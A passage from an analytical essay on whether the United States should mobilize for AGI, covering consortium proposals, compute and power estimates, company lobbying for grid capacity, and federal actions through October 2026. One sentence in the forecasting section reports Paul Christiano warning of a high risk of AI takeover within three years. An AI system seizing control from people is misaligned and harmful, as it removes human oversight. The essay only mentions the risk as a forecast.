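Benson Pham, who founded the Alexander Hamilton Society's chapter at San Diego State University, offers a looser design in a 2026 essay, Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*. He argues that companies can't solve the infrastructure problem alone. Transmission lines, nuclear licenses and grid connections, which he says can take up to seven years, require authority across several jurisdictions and longer commitments than a company can make. He rejects nationalization as well. He wants a National AGI Consortium to work alongside the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's program for using AI in science, and to do three jobs:

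- coordinate energy permits, grid connections and shared access to the national laboratories' computers
- fund research that no single company has enough reason to pay for, such as evaluation standards and interpretability, the study of how models work internally
- run competitive procurement, so that no company monopolizes federally supported resources

Companies would hold a majority on the consortium's board and match the federal money, which the government would release as they met milestones. The consortium could not develop AGI products of its own. Independent auditors would check its spending, the Defense Department would oversee it, and Congress would have to reauthorize it every five years. Pham takes many of these features from the War Production Board of the Second World War and from SEMATECH, a chip research consortium of the 1980s and 1990s.

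He gives no budget. Matching a tenth of what the four largest data center builders plan to invest in 2026 would cost the government about $73 billion a year. The research job would cost far less and wouldn't require anything like mobilization. It is also the easiest to defend, because companies have little reason to pay for results that their rivals can use for free.

One of the three objections Pham answers is that governments distort markets by picking winners. He says the consortium would only create the conditions for innovation and leave companies to compete. This is a good answer for permits, since a faster review for every transmission line favors nobody in particular. It is weaker for his proposals that the government underwrite infrastructure risk and guarantee demand, because somebody has to decide which power plant gets the guarantee and whose output the government will buy. Where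 grid capacity is short, connecting one data center sooner also delays another customer's connection.

He concedes that added policy conditions and permitting rules raised costs and delayed payments under the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. To limit such waste, he would design the new program with competition, milestones, audits and an expiry date. These rules are sensible, but the people who added conditions to the CHIPS program could add them to this one, and they would have another chance at each reauthorization.

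The five-year cycle also fits poorly with a short timeline. If Congress chartered the consortium in 2027, the first reauthorization would come in 2032, and under any short timeline made today, AGI would already have arrived. Until then, milestones and audits would have to hold the consortium accountable, and Pham doesn't say what the milestones would be.

Pham considers the most serious objection to be capture, in which companies bend the program to their own benefit. He relies on audits, competitive bidding and the example of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, whose program managers serve for only three to five years. But those managers work for the government, while the likely beneficiaries would hold a majority on the consortium's board. Pham then argues that the consortium needs a lasting coalition in Congress, which it would build by spreading its work among states with large utilities,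 districts with defense contractors, and research universities. He describes reauthorization as "the mechanism by which the coalition is periodically reaffirmed". Critics of industrial policy warn about a pattern close to this one. An expiry date is supposed to make it easy to end a program that is no longer useful, and a coalition of beneficiaries makes that much harder.

The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, adds that promoting national monopolies doesn't necessarily make a country more competitive. Pham's procurement rules and ban on consortium products would help prevent monopolies, but neither would stop the consortium's largest members from steering permits and guarantees toward their own sites.

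### How much compute a project could gather

Neither the Commission nor Pham estimates how much a project would speed up AI progress. Berg and Ho made such an estimate in July 2025, but for a hypothetical project far more centralized than either proposal.

| | Commission's program | Pham's consortium | Berg and Ho's hypothetical project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who builds AGI | Not specified; companies would get federal contracts | Member companies, separately | One national project |
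| Companies' chips | No pooling specified | Companies keep them | The project pools them |
| Money | Multiyear, no amount given | Matched, no amount given | About $244 billion a year |
| Help with supply | DX rating | Permits, grid connections, guarantees | Priority orders |

They chose the budget by looking at earlier national projects. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of GDP, or $122 billion a year today, and NASA took about 0.8% during the Apollo program, or $244 billion. They assumed the larger sum for three years and asked how big a training run the resulting chips could complete in 100 days:

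0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2×10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2×10²⁹ FLOP

The 0.8 is the share of the money that buys hardware. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, with a dollar buying 30% more computing each year. The next figure is what a dollar's worth of H100 could do in 2025, and 8.64 million seconds is 100 days. The 0.4 means the chips do useful arithmetic at 40% of their maximum speed, and the 2 comes from using less precise numbers, which doubles that maximum.

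Their other method starts from about $99 billion of AI hardware already in the United States and extends the trend in Nvidia's sales. That gives 27 million H100-equivalents and about 3×10²⁹ FLOP. Their headline figure of 2×10²⁹ lies between the two methods' results. It is about 500 times the compute of Grok 3, the largest training run at the time, and 10,000 times that of GPT-4. The 3×10²⁹ estimate looks a little high. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the formula gives 1.9×10²⁹ FLOP for 27 million of them, almost exactly the headline figure.

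The completion date matters more than these differences. Three years of spending from July 2025 would last until mid-2028, and in the formula the third year's purchases supply 42% of the compute. Finishing the run by the end of 2027 was therefore already optimistic when Berg and Ho wrote.

They say the project would put the United States about two years ahead of schedule. The largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, so two years of growth would make them about 16 times larger. They attribute roughly one of those years to pooling the country's AI compute, which would give the project four or five times as much as the largest developer had.

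The other year can't come from buying extra chips, since the $244 billion a year was roughly what Nvidia's American customers were on course to spend anyway. The remaining factor of three or four has to come from giving one training run a much larger share of the pooled chips, with enough electricity at one site to run them. The new construction would therefore be mainly power plants. Fewer chips would be left for experiments and for serving customers during the run.

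Berg and Ho's power estimate of 7.4 GW is probably too low. They assume that the chips do useful arithmetic at 40% of their maximum speed, and they reduce electricity use to 40% as well, but a chip working at that rate can still draw most of its maximum power. Without that reduction, 27 million H100-equivalents would need 18.5 GW. The true figure is probably between the two, because servers rarely draw their full rated power. Anything above 8.8 GW would exceed the new gas capacity that Berg and Ho counted on for 2027, which weakens their conclusion that power would be no tighter a limit than chips.

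Alternatively, they suggest expanding sites such as Abilene and Homer City with electricity requisitioned from nearby power plants. They write that the Defense Production Act allows this. However, the act's requisitioning powers lapsed in 1953, so the government would need priority or allocation orders, or a new law.

Berg and Ho neither recommend nor predict a project, and they assume it would have ample money and political support. They warn that a war over Taiwan, which might prompt a project, could also cut off the supply of chips. They leave out the effect of such large purchases on prices. They also note that developers have to run a series of smaller experiments before a very large training run, and that more chips don't shorten these steps much. They cite GPT-4.5, which took longer and needed far more human effort than OpenAI expected.

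### What a project would add in 2026

In 2026, the four largest data center builders plan to invest about three times Berg and Ho's figure of $244 billion a year. Not all of that investment is for AI, but a public project on Berg and Ho's scale would no longer be unusually large. Adding its budget to private spending might not buy much more hardware, because suppliers are already delivering late.

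Pooling could still make a difference. Amazon, the biggest spender, accounts for about 30% of the four companies' planned investment, so combining all four would give a project roughly 3.3 times Amazon's share. If the largest training runs still grow fourfold a year, that increase equals about ten months of growth. This estimate is crude because spending isn't the same as compute and the companies rent many of their chips to other AI developers. Their chips also differ in type and location, so a project could not easily combine them for one training run.

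Ten months would be a large gain if China were only a few months behind, as Pham believes, and a small one if it were years behind. A single project would also lose the benefit of several independent attempts. When companies compete, progress depends on the best-managed one and another's technical mistake does limited harm, whereas a single project has to choose the right managers and methods the first time.

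Priority would help a single project more than an industry. A lone buyer with a DX rating gets its orders filled first, but the Commission's plan to rate items across the whole AI ecosystem could give many companies the same priority.

The government's biggest contribution would probably be secrecy. Intelligence agencies know more than any company about stopping foreign spies, and a national project could require security clearances and isolate its computers. But secrecy would make the project harder to fund, because companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars expecting to sell what they build. If the government kept the best models to itself, much of that private money would probably disappear, and taxpayers would have to replace it. A government could instead write strict security requirements into contracts and let companies keep selling their models, which would give up some secrecy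 to preserve the investment.

### Whether a project is inevitable

Aschenbrenner's claim that a national project will come whether or not people want it rests largely on AI's military importance. By the same reasoning, electricity should have had its own Manhattan Project, since modern armies and tank factories cannot operate without it. Yet private companies did much of the work of developing and spreading electricity, and armed forces buy it as customers, usually not the largest ones. Steel and computers followed a similar course. The Pentagon paid for the network that grew into the internet, but that project was far cheaper and less secret than the atomic bomb.

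Governments can leave such industries mostly private because military secrets tend to lie in the last few steps of production. An air force can keep a bomber's design secret without hiding how generators work. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the government oversaw so much of the supply chain and because a bomb is useful only as a weapon. Ball, in Hyperdimensional, also leans toward seeing AGI as a general technology that helps people design, build and supply weapons. The Commission's estimate that security uses need only a fraction of commercial AI infrastructure fits this view.

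AI differs from electricity in ways that favor more government control. A spy who steals a model's weights has the finished model and needs only chips to run it, while a spy who steals the plans for a generator still has to build one. Leaving the models in private hands and keeping secret only the software that makes them more capable may also offer little protection. Early AI models needed such software to carry out long tasks, but small companies built it cheaply, and a rival state could too. An AGI would need even less additional software.

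These are good reasons to guard model weights and restrict chip exports, but much weaker reasons to merge companies or take over their data centers. A government could instead set security rules for the largest developers, or help defend their networks in return for a say in important decisions. Some form of government control therefore looks far more likely than a consolidated project.

Officials might also act too late for a project to work. If they become convinced only after somebody builds AGI, several companies and countries may already have the chips and methods to build their own. A government would have a better chance of gaining control if AI learned to do many ordinary jobs, which officials would find hard to ignore, several years before it could do AI research by itself.

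## What AI companies asked for and what the US government did

AI companies have mainly lobbied Washington to remove obstacles to construction and let them do the building, which is a smaller role for government than running a national project. They can raise the money and buy chips, turbines and land themselves, but they still need permits to build.

*Build AI in America*, a July 2025 report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains why permits matter on a short timeline. A gigawatt-scale data center may take 18 to 24 months to build. Builders need almost every approval before they can start, so a data center due to open in 2028 needs its permits in 2026. But utilities typically take four to six years to approve a power plant's connection to the grid, and new transmission lines have taken more than ten years on average since 2005.

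If procedure causes much of that delay, the government can shorten it without spending much, and investors lose their own money if demand for AI falls short. But the companies have asked for much more than faster procedures, and the case for their more expensive requests depends much more on the forecast being right.

### Anthropic's 50 gigawatts

Anthropic made its first request in March 2025, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited suggestions for an AI plan. Anthropic (2025) wrote that "powerful AI" could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, can do anything a person can do at a computer, and can work alone for days or weeks. This definition is close to AGI but sets a higher bar for intellect. Anthropic projected that training a single leading model would take about 5 gigawatts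 by 2027 and suggested a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for AI by the same year.

Four months later, *Build AI in America* postponed the deadline to 2028 and changed the 50 GW from an addition to total capacity for AI. The paper argued from a forecast of electricity demand instead of a date for powerful AI. Anthropic expected to use 2 GW for a single training run in 2027 and 5 GW for one in 2028.

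Anthropic reaches its 50 GW estimate in two ways. First, it takes outside forecasts for 2028, such as RAND's 117 GW for AI worldwide, and assumes that the United States keeps its current share of data center power use, which is almost half. Second, it adds up the needs of leading developers. Four or five of them would each need 5 GW for training, or 20 to 25 GW in total, and many experts expect that running finished models will need at least as much.

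Like Aschenbrenner's 100 GW, this is an estimate of what companies would want in a fast-growing market, and it doesn't show that AGI requires that much. Running 50 GW all year would use 438 TWh, about 90% of what all the world's data centers used in 2025. Real use would be lower, since data centers rarely run at full capacity, but the figure is still large compared with the 1,000 TWh the IEA projects for all data centers worldwide in 2030.

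If powerful AI arrived in late 2026, its developers would have trained it before most of the 50 GW existed. The new power would help them run and improve the system, but it wouldn't help them build it first.

A forecast that slips by a year in four months is a poor basis for ordering a fixed number of power plants. Stepler reported that Anthropic's national security lead, Benjamin Della Rocca, still considered AI's future energy needs uncertain in March 2026 (*How much energy does AI really need?*, 2026). Faster permits suit that uncertainty better than a fixed target because builders can respond to demand as it appears.

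Anthropic's main proposal is to offer data center builders federal land. On private land, a data center needs state and local land-use permits. These requirements often stop energy projects, and federal officials can do little to speed up the permits. On federal land, a data center instead needs a review under the National Environmental Policy Act, and federal agencies control how long that takes. They could study the general effects of data centers before choosing any sites, then reuse the study for each one. The Energy Department could also become a partner in new transmission lines and approve them in place of state regulators.

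Other proposals ask the government to do more than remove obstacles. Anthropic suggests loan guarantees for makers of grid equipment, and a reserve of transformers and turbines that the government would buy when prices fell below a set level. As a last resort, it says, the president could use the Defense Production Act to make utilities connect data centers for training the most advanced models, but only if a data center needed the connection and there was no other way to provide it.

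### OpenAI's 100 gigawatts a year

That October, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked the same White House office for a much larger amount, a national target of 100 GW of new generating capacity every year. OpenAI publicly called this "an ambitious national project". The United States had added 51 GW in 2024, while China had added 429 GW, a difference Lehane calls the "electron gap".

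The target covers ordinary growth in demand and the replacement of old plants as well as AI. Five years at that rate would add 500 GW, while OpenAI had committed to 10 GW at the time, or 2% of that. The comparison with China can also mislead, because much of China's new capacity is solar and wind, which produce far less electricity per gigawatt over a year than a gas or nuclear plant running around the clock.

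Lehane wants the government both to "step back" and to "lean in". His best idea for stepping back is probably to connect large users to the grid sooner if they agree to cut their consumption when it is strained. He says OpenAI designs its data centers to do this. The cost would be small. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the capital cost of a data center at about $45,000 per H100 chip, or $11,250 a year over a four-year life. Shutting down for 50 hours a year would waste about $64 of that per chip, far less than would be lost if the chip sat idle for a year waiting for a connection.

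Lehane wants Congress to extend the tax credit for chip factories to transformers, AI servers and AI data centers. OpenAI and its partners were planning to invest over $400 billion in three years through their data center program, Stargate. If all of that qualified, every ten percentage points of credit would cost the Treasury over $40 billion. Lehane also asks for grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers, and for a strategic reserve of copper, aluminum and other materials. He thinks direct funding could cut lead times for grid equipment from years to months.

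A shortage of skilled workers may limit what subsidies can achieve. An analysis that OpenAI commissioned found that the company's building plans over the next five years would need about 20% of the country's existing skilled tradespeople, such as specialized electricians and mechanics. Lehane presents this as an opportunity for workers, and for many it would be. But if one company needs a fifth of these workers, a subsidy that starts many more projects at once will mostly raise wages until more people finish training.

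### Power in exchange for security

The Institute for Progress proposed a different bargain in 2025. In "Special Compute Zones", the federal government would help companies quickly build clusters of at least 5 GW each. The zones would eventually total tens to hundreds of gigawatts. In *Compute in America*, a talk about the proposal, Datta gave a time frame of three to five years for the first clusters.

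In return, the companies would have to protect their models against the best foreign spies. The institute argues that they spend too little on this because they are racing one another, and a company that slows down to improve its security may fall behind. The country as a whole would bear much of the harm from a theft. Faster access to power is the most valuable thing the government can offer these companies, so making it conditional on security would give companies with good security a commercial advantage. This is a better reason for public help than any in OpenAI's letter, because the public would get security that the market doesn't provide.

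The institute's reason for public lending is weaker. A new gas plant takes about 20 years to pay for itself, while AI chips last about four, so a data center's owner could move elsewhere long before the plant has recovered its cost. Investors in newer technologies, such as small reactors and advanced geothermal wells, also risk construction costing far more than planned. The institute wants the government to take on some of these risks.

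But by its own estimate, a year's electricity costs only about 5% as much as a year's share of the data center's capital cost. A company could pay double for power with little effect on its total costs, so it could also afford to invest in power plants directly. The institute agrees that the largest companies have strong enough finances to do this and criticizes them for mostly signing contracts to buy power instead. Their free cash flow has since fallen sharply, so this argument is somewhat weaker than it was in 2025.

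Some of the institute's proposed tools are strong. It would have the government give priority ratings to orders for turbines, transformers and switchgear. It also suggests that agencies could classify parts of environmental reviews, which would make it harder for opponents to challenge projects in court. Private companies would still decide what to build, but people living nearby would lose much of their chance to object.

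| Request | Date behind the request | Power | Main actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI as soon as late 2026 or 2027 | 50 GW more for AI by 2027 | Faster permits, federal land, some existing federal funds |
| Anthropic, July 2025 | Electricity demand in 2028 | At least 50 GW for AI by 2028 | Federal land, faster reviews, loan guarantees, compulsory grid connections as a last resort |
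| OpenAI, October 2025 | China's goal of leading in AI by 2030 | 100 GW a year for the whole country | Faster permits, wider tax credits, loans and guarantees for manufacturers |
| Institute for Progress, 2025 | First clusters in three to five years | At least 5 GW per cluster | Special zones, priority orders and loans, with security conditions |

### The dispute over a federal backstop

Nine days after Lehane's letter, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, appeared to ask for much more. Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?* reported that she said at a Wall Street Journal event that she expected the government to provide a "backstop", meaning a loan guarantee, for the company's data center financing.

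Friar soon withdrew the remark as clumsily worded, according to Albergotti's *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout* (2025). David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there would be "no federal bailout for AI", Tom's Hardware reported. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "we do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers", in a post quoted in Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). A day later, officials ruled out a backstop, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

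Altman's denial is consistent with the letter. Lehane had asked for loan guarantees for manufacturers and a tax credit for data centers, but not for guarantees on data center debt. A tax credit costs the Treasury money even when a project succeeds, but investors bear the losses if it fails. A guarantee costs little while AI is booming, but if demand collapsed, many borrowers would probably default at once and the government would have to pay the debts it had guaranteed.

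Guarantees for manufacturers still expose taxpayers to some of that risk. Anthropic recommends them partly because makers of transformers and circuit breakers are afraid to expand when AI's growing need for power "might flag". If it did, the government would cover the loss. These guarantees are still much safer than guarantees on data centers, because other customers need transformers too, while a building full of outdated AI chips has few other uses.

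Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, wrote to Sacks that November to ask about any plans to "prop up" AI companies with taxpayers' money (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). In January she called tax credits and loan guarantees "important tools", but objected to using them in ways that leave taxpayers with the risk while executives and investors get rich (Senator Warren's office, 2026).

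The administration had ruled out a rescue but not subsidies. The AI Now Institute points out that, in its July 2025 order on data center permits, the administration directed the commerce secretary to start an initiative to provide financial support for qualifying projects.

### The talk of government stakes

By June 2026 the discussion had moved from guarantees to ownership. Senior officials had discussed taking stakes in the big AI companies, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, and Altman had suggested that OpenAI could give the government shares. Fortune (2026) reported that he had been pitching the idea privately for months. On June 2 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill for a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares.

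Three days later, President Trump described a plan in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Sacks, who had left his post by then, opposed the whole idea, calling Sanders's version a "stupidity tax" and warning against nationalization (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

In early July it emerged that OpenAI might give the government a 5% stake in itself and hoped other AI companies would do the same, though the talks were "very preliminary", according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). None of the others had indicated they would take part. Sanders's office valued his fund, which would own 50% of the AI companies, at $7 trillion, enough for an annual dividend of $1,000 per American, according to Tom's Hardware. On the same assumptions,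 a 5% stake in the same companies would be worth $700 billion and pay each person about $100 a year.

A donated stake has little to do with mobilization, because the company receives no money to build with. By contrast, Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reported that the government often took its stakes in chipmakers, miners and quantum computing companies in exchange for federal money that Congress had meant to come without such conditions. Those deals did provide financing, though the government might have got the same factories without taking shares.

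Axios notes that ownership would also give the government a financial interest when it decides whether to limit the release of a model, since it would gain from having OpenAI's products on sale. The government has already made such a decision, delaying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 only days before the 5% figure became public. Taking equal stakes in every AI company would remove the temptation to favor one of them, but the government would still profit from approving releases.

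### The federal record, January 2025 to October 2026

In January 2025, President Biden's order on AI infrastructure offered federal sites for gigawatt-scale training clusters. Della Rocca, who later joined Anthropic, said in ChinaTalk's *How to Build Compute in America* that the country would need such clusters to keep its lead if AI training continued along the same lines. He had a part in both the order and Anthropic's plan for federal land, which may help explain why they are so similar.

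The Institute for Progress criticized the order for requiring only clean power, which it thought would take longer to expand than gas. It also thought the order lacked a full plan for faster permits, offered no solution to the turbine shortage, and set security rules too weak to stop the theft of the most important models.

On his first day in office, President Trump declared a national energy emergency under the National Emergencies Act, which let agencies approve energy projects through faster procedures. He cited the cost and reliability of energy in general. The White House paper *The Economic Benefits of Unleashing American Energy* (2025) estimated that his energy policies could raise GDP by at least 0.56% to 1.90% by 2035, with deregulation accounting for 0.25 to 0.67 percentage points. These benefits would take a decade to arrive, so this case for more energy doesn't depend on AGI.

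In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration promised faster permits for data centers and power. Anthropic said the plan's focus on infrastructure was consistent with the company's March request. The administration was less willing to restrict what companies could sell. Anthropic had also asked for tighter export controls on chips, and it listed strict controls among the steps still needed.

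The White House's order on permits, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), came out on July 23 and replaced Biden's. It cites only the president's general authority under the Constitution and federal law. That authority lets him direct agencies and open federal land, but it doesn't let him provide new funding or cancel state permits for projects on private land. In October the Energy Department recommended that federal regulators take charge of connecting very large users to the grid and set standard rules for those connections. Lehane welcomed the recommendation.

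The clearest results so far are on federal land. One is an AI campus in Kentucky that the Energy Department is planning with NextEra Energy, Brookfield and three utilities, according to NOTUS's *Trump Administration Announces Another Data Center on Federal Land*. Federal sites let developers avoid some local fights over permits. But Bazilian and Owens concluded in *The Federal AI Land Rush Is an Execution Test* (July 2026) that this removes only one obstacle, and that environmental review, power, grid connections, financing and construction are harder.

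Under Anthropic's target timetable, agencies would choose sites and builders by December 2025 and finish environmental reviews by June 2026, and data centers would be completed by early 2028. Given Anthropic's construction times, a site that breaks ground in January 2027 would open between July 2028 and January 2029, after the target date. It would still be useful for most purposes, but late for a company that expected to need 5 GW in 2028.

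The Genesis Mission has the largest identified budget of these programs. President Trump created it in November 2025 and put the Energy Department in charge. In his order, he compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The congressional commission on China had made the same comparison a year earlier when it called for an AGI program, but the Genesis Mission is meant to speed up science, not to build AGI.

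In July 2026 the government announced the Genesis Mission's first 278 projects and more than $5 billion in federal commitments, according to *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026). The mission's consortium has over 340 members, including 157 companies and 142 universities. The mission's research challenges include the causes of chronic disease, weapons design and a better power grid. The mission may be excellent for science, but its budget is less than 1% of what the four largest data center builders plan to invest in 2026. It also does little to give AI companies more chips or power, because it mainly uses AI in laboratories.

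The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) announced an order, signed by the president on September 29, 2026, to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The White House website soon listed "Lead the World in SI" among its priorities, where it had previously listed AI. Renaming AI doesn't increase the supply of electrical transformers, and it makes the vocabulary less useful, because an official who applies "superintelligence" to today's chatbots will need another word for the systems that short timelines are about.

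In October 2026 the Energy Department turned to Defense Production Act funds to get more out of the existing grid because a Biden-era infrastructure grant was running out, according to *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid* (Boudreau, 2026). The president had cleared the way in April by waiving the act's usual limits for grid equipment, and in August he issued an order on grid equipment. To the extent that the October money replaces the grant, it continues earlier support rather than adding to it.

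| Action | Legal authority | Money | Result so far | Main reason given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI infrastructure order, January 2025 | Presidential order on the use of federal land | Offered sites | Replaced in July 2025 | Keeping the US lead in AI |
| Energy emergency, January 2025 | National Emergencies Act | Faster procedures | Emergency permitting for energy projects | Cost and reliability of energy |
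| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Policy plan, which agencies carry out under other laws | Depends on those laws | Set priorities for later orders | Keeping the US lead in AI |
| Data center permitting order, July 2025 | General presidential authority | Commerce Department to start financial support | Data center projects on federal land, including Kentucky | Technological lead and national security |
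| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Presidential order to the Energy Department | Over $5 billion in commitments | First 278 projects | Faster scientific discovery |
| "Super Intelligence" order, September 2026 | Presidential order | Changes a term | New wording on the White House site | A new era of AI |
| Grid funding, October 2026 | Defense Production Act | Defense funds in place of a shrinking grant | Just beginning | More capacity from the existing grid |

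### How often AGI is the reason

These documents rely very little on a date for AGI. The clearest exception is Anthropic's March 2025 letter, in which the company opens with a forecast of powerful AI and then asks for electricity. Lehane refers to China seven times in his letter and uses the phrase "artificial general intelligence" twice, both times in a statement of OpenAI's mission. None of the federal actions in the table rests mainly on a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Even the "Super Intelligence" order treats the new era as already under way.

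Competition, above all with China, is the most common reason given. It appears in all four requests, and keeping the US lead is an aim of Biden's order, the Action Plan and the permitting order. Energy supply is the main reason given for the emergency declaration and the October funding. Jobs usually come second or third and are most prominent in Lehane's letter, which claims that the first $1 trillion of AI infrastructure could add more than 5% to GDP over three years. That estimate comes from OpenAI's internal analysis, so it deserves little weight until someone else reproduces it.

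Officials and executives have good reasons to leave AGI out of their arguments, so its absence doesn't show that they privately expect it to be far off. Members of Congress who doubt AGI may still vote for jobs and cheaper power, and the White House now also promotes a Ratepayer Protection Pledge. It is also much easier to justify using the Defense Production Act with a shortage of electrical transformers than with a forecast about AI.

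The government's reason for building still affects what it builds and when it stops. A power plant that opens in 2032 is a success if the goal is more energy, and nobody has to cancel it if AGI doesn't appear, but it is four years late if the goal is to be ready for AGI in 2028. The orders since January 2025 mostly suit the energy goal, because they make construction easier in general. Someone confident in a short timeline would want deadlines for particular sites, and would want to know well before 2028 which sites were going to miss them.

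## The case that mobilization is premature

Someone can expect AGI within a decade and still think a national buildout would be a mistake today. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive precisely enough to plan power plants around it, or how much compute it will need. A government that waits can also act later with better information.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) breaks the short-timeline view into three claims: AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very shortly afterwards. He points out that each claim combines a direction with a speed. The case for mobilization depends mostly on the speeds. If the same things happened over 30 years, companies and utilities could build what AI needs at their usual pace.

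### Forecasts at the end of 2026

In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, gives one of the widest ranges of timelines. It does not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and it would be "moderately surprised" if that were still two decades away.

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a future in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Many leaders of the top AI companies expect more computing power to keep producing better models at a predictable rate. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that if they are right, superintelligence could be three to five years away. He adds that other researchers are more skeptical and that progress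 will take new breakthroughs as well as scale.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026).

These forecasts are hard to combine because they concern different events. AI that beats any human would have to be more capable than AGI, and a takeover would require AI that is both very capable and out of control. Christiano's "high risk" could also mean a probability below 50%. Still, anyone who sees a high risk of takeover by late 2029 must think very capable AI is at least as likely to exist by then. Christiano's expertise makes his view hard to dismiss, but he gave a judgment rather than a calculation that others can check.

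Not everyone who expects short timelines supports mobilization. Kokotajlo and colleagues recommend delaying superintelligence until 2040. MIRI's researchers expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade.

The spread of forecasts matters more to a planner than the average. A government that builds for AGI in 2029 but gets it in 2040 will have replaced its chips at least once, and probably twice, before AGI arrives. The power plants would last, but they might be in the wrong places for the hardware in use by then.

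### What current models can do

Some older reasons for expecting a long wait have not held up, including Dean Ball's expectation in late 2024 that the next large models would disappoint. The leading models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and prominent skeptic of short timelines, says many companies have basically reached the point where AI writes all their code. Arguments for waiting that assume AI can't do long or commercially useful work rely on outdated evidence.

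The stronger remaining doubt is whether AI can do work that is hard to grade. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee (*Our latest work*). Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*).

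Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks where a computer can verify success and tasks where a person has to judge it. Most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with verifiable answers, so a forecast based on those tests could predict automation too early. Even if models keep improving at the same rate on the tested tasks, they could improve more slowly at the rest of AI research.

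This is good evidence that AGI hadn't arrived by November 2026, but weaker evidence about whether it will arrive by 2029. The finding that no model met the employee standard doesn't show how far short the models fell, and one that just missed it might pass a year later. Narayanan himself accepts that AI could soon overcome its current limits in creativity and judgment.

### Fast progress with slow effects

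Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the best-known argument for patience in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI may progress quickly in the laboratory but predict slower change everywhere else. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they count as "normal" technologies even though both were transformative. Both took decades to spread through the economy because organizations had to change how they worked before they got much out of them.

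Their 2026 essay with Rishi Bommasani keeps this position but gives more attention to AI that improves itself. The three expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of the effects will depend on how fast people and organizations change. In medicine, for example, they think AI may well find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years. They see this as a reason to look for faster ways of testing drugs. They also want society to put far more effort into resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm.

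Even people who emphasize scaling accept part of this. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that by 2030 the physical side of scientific research will probably have advanced proportionally less than anything digital.

If AGI's effects are slow, a country that gets it a year or two late loses less. Suppose two countries each need 20 years to work AGI into their factories, hospitals and armies. A two-year head start would be a real advantage, but the country behind would have many years to copy, buy or develop what it lacks. The case for mobilization relies heavily on the risk of permanent defeat, and that risk would be much lower.

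The argument has an important gap, because an AI company can use its own models for research without waiting for hospitals or courts to adopt them. If this sped up AI research enough, one company could pull far ahead while the rest of the economy had barely changed. Intelligence agencies could probably also adopt some uses of AI, such as finding software flaws, faster than a health system could.

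Narayanan replies that many people had hoped or feared a year earlier that software output would explode once AI wrote nearly all the code, but companies now release software only moderately faster, and it remains unclear how much users have gained. He expects the same in other cognitive jobs, where AI would do every task that people can specify and people would do the essential but hard-to-specify work in between. He also cites evidence that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed, and he thinks AI could make this worse if everyone gets their ideas from similar models.

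Programming is a fair precedent but a short one, because the models that write nearly all the code have existed for only about a year, and companies may need longer to reorganize around them. The precedent also involves AI that still needs people to do the rest of the work. By definition, AGI could do nearly all of that work too, so Narayanan's argument is stronger evidence that AGI will arrive later than it is that the effects will be slow once AGI exists.

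*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first but says it doesn't follow that AI is normal. This seems right, because a technology that can eventually do its own research could have a slow early period and a fast later one, and the early period would look much the same whether or not a fast one followed.

The 2025 essay also doesn't establish how much to spend on insurance. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they think of as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it, but governments buy insurance against outcomes far from the median. Someone could accept their median and still think there is a 20% chance of AGI by 2031, which might be enough to justify a good deal of preparation. Their advice that governments treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in its own right is more useful here, since better evidence costs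 far less than power plants.

### How much compute AGI will need

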